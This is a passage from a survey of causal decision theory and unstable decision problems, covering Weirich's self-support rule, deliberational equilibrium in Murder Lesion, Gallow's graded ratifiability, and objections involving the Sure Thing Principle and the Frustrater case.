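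Rabinowicz has two further criticisms, which apply to every kind of stability requirement. One is that such a requirement conflicts with a condition of "indifference", under which two actions are equally choiceworthy if they would lead to the same outcome in every state. Suppose a red button and a blue button each pay 10 if an accurate predictor expected the agent to press red, and nothing otherwise. A green button always pays 5. Supposing the agent presses red, no other button looks better. Supposing the agent presses blue, green looks better, and no path leads from green back to blue. Weirich's rule therefore eliminates blue and selects red, although the two buttons would pay the same whatever the predictor expected.

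The button example also illustrates the other criticism, that following a stability requirement is a form of "wishful acting". The agent prefers red to blue because pressing red is a sign of a favorable prediction, even though it doesn't cause that prediction. This should worry anyone who accepted Weirich's rule because it respects causal reasoning in Newcomb's problem. Rabinowicz favors a related property called retrievability. It is distinct from full stability but also guarantees moderate stability, and a rule based on it can satisfy both dominance and indifference.

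### Self-support in Weirich's later books

Weirich's later work still allows choices that leave the agent with an incentive to switch, but explains them differently. In 1986, he counted an incentive as futile if pursuing it led back to the original option. *Reasons and Incentives* counts an incentive as futile if pursuing it is part of an endless pursuit of incentives. If that condition is sufficient for futility, the change does not help with the constructed example, because every option in it leaves the agent with an incentive to take another, so the pursuit never ends.

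Weirich could still exclude One on other grounds. The book's next chapter, *Strategic Equilibrium* (1998), allows that an agent may have a sufficient reason to switch that isn't an incentive of this kind. Dominance could be such a reason. If the agent discarded dominated options before applying the rule, One would be excluded and the rule would select Third. The buyer in the sale would still decline, because declining is not dominated. But dominance would then be an extra principle that the account of futile incentives doesn't explain, and the conflict with indifference would remain.

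In the preface to *Equilibrium and Rationality* (1998), Weirich explicitly assumes that an agent has a rational choice in every situation and that a rational choice is self-supporting. Some problems have no ratifiable option, so on these assumptions self-support has to be a weaker requirement than ratifiability. Peterson reports that Weirich still holds in his 2010 book that every decision problem has a self-supporting option.

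The assumption that a rational choice always exists is questionable. For problems without a stable solution, Schwarz considers the possibilities that every option is irrational, that decision theory offers no guidance, and that it is indeterminate which options are permissible. Someone who holds one of these views can keep the stricter requirement of ratifiability, but must then accept that the man in Damascus may have no rational choice, or none that decision theory can identify.

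## Two rival answers to instability

Weirich's rule is meant for ideal agents who think instantaneously. They suppose each option in turn and compare the results, without being inclined first toward one option and then toward another. Brian Skyrms assumed instead that deliberation takes time and changes the agent's beliefs. If so, causal decision theory may not need a new rule, because deliberation can bring the agent to a point where the theory's advice stops changing. Philosophers who find this unsatisfying have looked for a causal theory whose advice doesn't depend on which option the agent is inclined to choose.

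### Deliberating until the options tie

In Skyrms's model, the agent assigns a probability to each option and calculates its causal expected utility. The probability-weighted average of these utilities is the value of the status quo. The agent then raises the probabilities of options that look better than the status quo and lowers the probabilities of those that look worse. This changes the agent's other beliefs, so the agent recalculates and adjusts again. Joyce's *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009) gives one such rule for cases where all the utilities are positive. To get an option's new probability, the agent multiplies its current probability by its expected utility and divides by the value of the status quo.

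Suppose that in the version of Death in Damascus with a bonus for staying, the man starts out 50% confident that he will stay. Staying is then worth 6 and going 5, so the status quo is worth 5.5. By Joyce's rule, his confidence in staying rises to 0.5 × 6 ÷ 5.5, or about 54.5%. The next round raises it to about 55.8%, and further rounds bring it closer to 56.25%, where the two cities tie. There he has no reason to adjust his beliefs further, so he is in a deliberational equilibrium. He may overshoot if he revises his beliefs in large steps, but Armendt notes that he will still reach the tie if the steps shrink suitably over time.

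At the tie, causal decision theory permits either city, whereas Weirich's rule selects Damascus. The man's estimates are also rather optimistic, since he values each city at 5.5 but can expect only 2 if he stays and 1 if he goes. In Schwarz's case where Death foresees how indecision will end, even the tie is unstable, because firmly choosing either city looks better than remaining undecided.

When options reinforce themselves, as in the Nice Demon case, deliberation can lead the agent to either option, depending on the agent's initial leaning. Weirich's rule selects the option with the larger reward regardless of that leaning.

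### Murder Lesion

Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) made unstable problems prominent again. In one of Egan's cases, Mary is considering shooting her rival, Alfred. Hitting him would be worth 10 to her, missing −10, and refraining 0. She knows that a certain brain lesion makes people both more likely to attempt murder and likely to miss. Egan thinks shooting would be irrational, and that causal decision theory wrongly implies that she should shoot.

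Joyce gives figures for a version of the case. Of the people in Mary's position, 30% have the lesion. Of those with the lesion, 70% shoot and always miss, while 10% of those without it shoot and always hit. Mary is therefore 28% likely to shoot. The probability that she has the lesion is 0.75 if she shoots and 0.125 if she refrains.

Shooting initially has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so it looks better than refraining. But shooting is worth −5 on the supposition that Mary shoots and 7.5 on the supposition that she refrains, so neither act is ratifiable. Joyce points out that Harper's remedy of randomizing doesn't help, because using a chance device gives no evidence about whether Mary has the lesion. Supposing she uses one, shooting is still worth 4, more than any mixture of shooting and refraining.

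Shooting is worth 7.5 − 12.5s, where s is the probability that Mary will shoot. It ties with refraining when s is 0.6, at which point she is 50% likely to have the lesion. To apply Joyce's rule, one can add 10 to every utility so that they are all positive. Mary's confidence that she will shoot then rises from 28% to about 35%, 42% and 47% in the first three rounds, and continues towards 60%.

Armendt uses this process to explain Egan's intuition. Mary first thinks that shooting would probably work, then notices that her preference for it is evidence of the lesion. If she stops there, refraining looks better, and causal decision theory recommends it. But deciding to refrain would be evidence that she doesn't have the lesion. Armendt thinks Egan has stopped the deliberation at an arbitrary point and then criticized the theory for what it recommended before that point.

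The figure of 60% assumes that Mary keeps the probability of the lesion given each act fixed, and so revises her view of how the lesion affects people like her. Joyce calls this "free" updating. With "constrained" updating, Mary continues to believe that 70% of people with the lesion shoot and 10% of people without it do, and the tie comes when she is 40% confident that she will shoot. Joyce leans towards constrained updating in this case, but has no principled argument against free updating.

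### When the agent may act

Joyce holds that causal decision theory provides Mary with a way to evaluate her options at every moment, but doesn't require her to act on every evaluation. Before acting, she should take account of all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause, and be able to believe confidently that she will maximize expected utility. At the start, she meets neither condition. She hasn't considered what her preference for shooting indicates, and shooting looks better only because she thinks she probably won't do it. At the tie she meets both, because neither act is worse than the other, and she may pick either. This answers part of the argument from foreknowledge, since she can be sure that she will maximize expected utility, but she still can't know which act she will perform.

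Frank Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2008), as Armendt describes it, requires a rational person to be in equilibrium all along. The step-by-step model only helps to show that an equilibrium exists. Arntzenius's agent is as idealized as Weirich's, but ends up with a tie where Weirich's agent has a definite choice. The dispute with Weirich is therefore about more than whether thinking takes time.

Arntzenius also counts foreseeable regret against an act. Mary would regret either act once she settled on it, so Arntzenius recommends a mixed act, which a person performs by acting while in the equilibrium state of belief. Joyce and Armendt tolerate the regret, since Mary can't avoid it by choosing either act outright. Whether updating is free or constrained matters more for Arntzenius than for Joyce, because it determines whether Mary's mixed act gives a 60% or a 40% chance of shooting.

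Armendt holds that the theory's advice is good at every stage of deliberation, even before the agent reaches equilibrium, so if Mary had to act immediately on her initial beliefs, she should shoot. He also points out that deliberating takes time and effort, and that equilibria can be hard to find in lopsided problems. Joyce would accept that an agent may stop early when thinking takes too much time or effort, so the two views differ little in practice.

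None of the three excludes shooting. An equilibrium, however Mary reaches it, will therefore not satisfy anyone who shares Egan's intuition that she must refrain.

### Graded ratifiability

Gallow, who wants stable advice, doubts that a theory really permits the man to go to Aleppo if going stops being permissible as soon as he decides to go. Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares use Death in Damascus to argue for functional decision theory, on which the man considers what would follow if the decision procedure that Death has modelled gave a particular answer.

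Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, proposes a theory that stays closer to causal decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is good news about what the predictor has already provided, and Gallow agrees that the agent should ignore such news. But a choice can also be news about how much good the agent is doing compared with the alternative. For two options, A and B, the theory compares:

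- A's improvement on B = the expected utility of A minus that of B, both on the supposition that the agent takes A
- B's improvement on A = the expected utility of B minus that of A, both on the supposition that the agent takes B

The agent should prefer the option with the higher figure. When neither option is ratifiable, both figures are negative, so the theory favors the option that falls short by less. David James Barnett calls this approach "graded ratifiability" and, according to Gallow, agrees with it for choices between two options.

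In Murder Lesion, shooting's improvement on refraining is −5 − 0 = −5, and refraining's improvement on shooting is 0 − 7.5 = −7.5, so graded ratifiability favors shooting. Weirich's rule favors refraining. Both acts are unopposed, since each has the higher expected utility on the supposition that Mary does the other, and refraining has the higher self-conditional expected utility (0, against −5 for shooting). This verdict assumes that supposing a different act revises the past as far back as the lesion. If the supposition revised only Mary's disposition to shoot, shooting would keep its initial value of 4, and Weirich's rule would select it.

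In Egan's other well-known case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and graded ratifiability does favor not pressing it. With the figures in Solomon, a world without psychopaths is worth 100 to Paul and his own death −1,000. He is 90% likely to be a psychopath if he presses and 5% likely if he doesn't. The table compares the two rules on this case and three others, including the black and white boxes that were a problem for Weirich's rule.

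| Problem | How far each option falls short, once chosen | Graded ratifiability | Weirich's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus with a bonus for staying | Stay 7, go 9 | Stay | Stay |
| Murder Lesion | Shoot 5, refrain 7.5 | Shoot | Refrain |
| Psychopath button | Press 890, refrain 45 | Refrain | Refrain |
| Black and white boxes | Black about $1,000,000, white about $1,000 | White | Black |

The last verdict counts in favor of graded ratifiability, since a single dollar shouldn't outweigh a missed million. But the theory's recommendation in Murder Lesion depends on how Mary's probabilities change as she deliberates. Gallow assumes that the probabilities of the states given each act stay fixed, as they do under free updating. Under constrained updating, when Mary reaches the tie, the probability of the lesion has become 0.875 if she shoots and 0.25 if she refrains. Shooting then falls short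 by 7.5 and refraining by 5, so the theory now recommends refraining.

With more than two options, the pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent has a reason of strength 115 to prefer P to Q, one of strength 80 to prefer Q to R, and one of strength 15 to prefer R to P. Barnett accepts all three preferences. Gallow thinks cyclic preferences are irrational, and therefore that the agent should drop the weakest preference and choose P.

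### Spencer's objection

In *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, Spencer (2019) objects to an early version of Gallow's theory with a variant of the shell game. If the predictor expected the agent to choose the first shell, that shell holds $5 and the others are empty. If the predictor expected the second or third, that shell holds $9, the other of the two holds $10, and the first is empty. The early version compared each option with its best alternative, so it ranked the first shell best, because the first doesn't fall short and the other two each fall short by $1. Spencer thinks this is wrong for an agent who doesn't expect to choose the first shell.

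The published theory avoids that verdict by comparing the shells in pairs. The second shell is $9 better than the first if the agent chooses the second, whereas the first is only $5 better than the second if the agent chooses the first. The third shell compares with the first in the same way, so the theory ranks the first shell last. But Spencer also thinks that an agent who is confident of choosing the first shell must choose it. No theory that ignores the agent's leanings can give both verdicts. How much this counts against graded ratifiability depends on whether leanings should matter, and its defenders deny that they should.

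Spencer more generally doubts theories in which an option's score depends on what other options are available. If all that ultimately matters is bringing about good outcomes, defenders of these theories have to explain why a high score makes a choice rational. Gallow can say that the score measures how much good the agent expects to do, but this doesn't explain why the agent should compare scores that rest on different suppositions. Spencer prefers to let different quantities determine what is rational in different problems, and lists Weirich among others who take this kind of view.

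Gallow and Spencer agree that it can be rational to choose a dominated option. In a case from Spencer and Ian Wells, a predictor guesses which of two boxes the agent will point to and puts $100 in the other. The predictor is always right if the agent points with the left hand, but no better than chance if the agent pays a small fee to point with the right. Paying is dominated, because pointing to the same box with the left hand would always save the fee. But paying gives the agent a 50% chance of $100 instead of almost certainly nothing. Gallow's theory and Weirich's rule both recommend paying. If cases like this are exceptions to the dominance principle, Rabinowicz's complaint that Weirich's rule can violate it is less damaging.

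### The Sure Thing Principle

Stable theories have to give up another attractive principle. Suppose someone offers an agent a bet that the world will end tonight. If it does end, nobody will collect, so taking the bet and refusing it are equally rational. The agent can therefore decide by supposing that it doesn't end. Gallow's causal version of Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle generalizes this. If the agent's choice has no influence on whether an event occurs, and two options are equally rational supposing it occurs, the agent should rank them as they would supposing it doesn't.

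Gallow proves that no plausible stable theory satisfies this principle. The proof assumes that an option is irrational if its best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every alternative. It also assumes that an agent who is neutral about risk can treat an expected amount like a known one. The argument then has two main steps:

1. The principle lets the agent ignore any state in which all the options pay the same. Such a state may be more likely given one option than given another, so adding it can shrink the gap between the options on one supposition and leave the gap on the other unchanged. If the principle holds, the relative sizes of the gaps can't matter. Every two-option problem in which each option looks worse once chosen is then equivalent to the symmetric Death in Damascus, and a stable theory must call it a tie.
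2. Now add to the symmetric problem a small chance, the same whichever option the agent takes, of a state in which A pays 1 and B pays nothing. A is better in that state, and the options tie otherwise, so the principle favors A. But each option still looks worse once chosen, so by the first step the options must tie.

A constructed example shows what this means for graded ratifiability. Suppose a guard perfectly predicts Mary's choice and unloads her gun half the time when he expects her to refrain. If the gun is empty, shooting and refraining are both worth 0. If it is loaded, Mary faces the original problem, in which graded ratifiability favors shooting. By the Sure Thing Principle, she should therefore shoot. But if we suppose she refrains, shooting is now worth only 3.75. Refraining then falls short of its alternative by less than shooting does, so by graded ratifiability she should refrain.

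Weirich's rule violates the principle too. Suppose the guard instead unloads the gun half the time when he expects Mary to shoot, and also leaves her a gift worth 20. She keeps the gift whatever she does, so it gives her no reason to shoot. Yet it raises the self-conditional expected utility of shooting from −5 to 7.5, and Weirich's rule now recommends shooting instead of refraining. This is a clear case of what Rabinowicz calls wishful acting.

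Gallow notes that Skyrms's and Joyce's theories, which let deliberation run, also violate the principle, although they aren't stable in Gallow's sense. Orthodox causal decision theory, which Armendt defends without additions, does satisfy it.

### A safe option

Spencer and Wells's "Frustrater" case is a further test of both approaches. An agent who can't randomize can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in box B if they expected the agent to take A, $100 in A if they expected B, and $50 in each if they expected the envelope. Spencer and Wells think the agent should take the envelope.

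Causal decision theory never recommends that a risk-neutral agent take the envelope. The boxes hold $100 between them in every case, so at least one always has an expected value of $50 or more. Solomon explains that deliberation makes the agent less and less likely to take the envelope, until the probability of taking it reaches zero.

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and its errors are split evenly between the other two options. An agent who takes either box expects only $7.50. An agent who chooses the envelope expects $10 less from it than from a box, while an agent who chooses a box expects $32.50 less from it than from the envelope, so graded ratifiability recommends the envelope. Weirich's rule does too, since all three options are unopposed and the envelope has the highest self-conditional expected utility.

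Solomon replies that the intuition reflects ordinary caution rather than a fault in causal decision theory. The reply uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. For a cautious agent, the function might square that probability. If the agent is 50% confident that the predictor expected the envelope and 25% confident for each box, a box is then worth (0.75² + 0.25²) × 50 = 31.25, less than the envelope's 40.

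Caution also changes where deliberation ends. With the same function and a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the three options tie when the agent is about 85% confident of taking the envelope. Solomon adds that causalists who consider this sort of caution irrational can also dismiss the intuition.

The reply also helps with a sequel in which the agent first chooses between taking $35 and entering a room where the Frustrater's offer is available. A risk-neutral causalist expects to take a box in that room and do badly, so they take the $35, although they could have entered and taken the envelope with $40. A cautious causalist who expects to take the envelope will enter.

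However, even a cautious agent shouldn't always take the envelope. An agent who is almost certain that the predictor expected the envelope will value each box at about $50, with very little risk, and should take one. Solomon accepts this because the only argument for taking the envelope whatever one's attitude to risk is that people who take boxes do worse on average, and causalists reject that kind of argument in Newcomb's problem. But the comparison with Newcomb's problem is as weak here as it was for Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer, since someone who takes an empty box from the Frustrater could have had $40 by taking the envelope.
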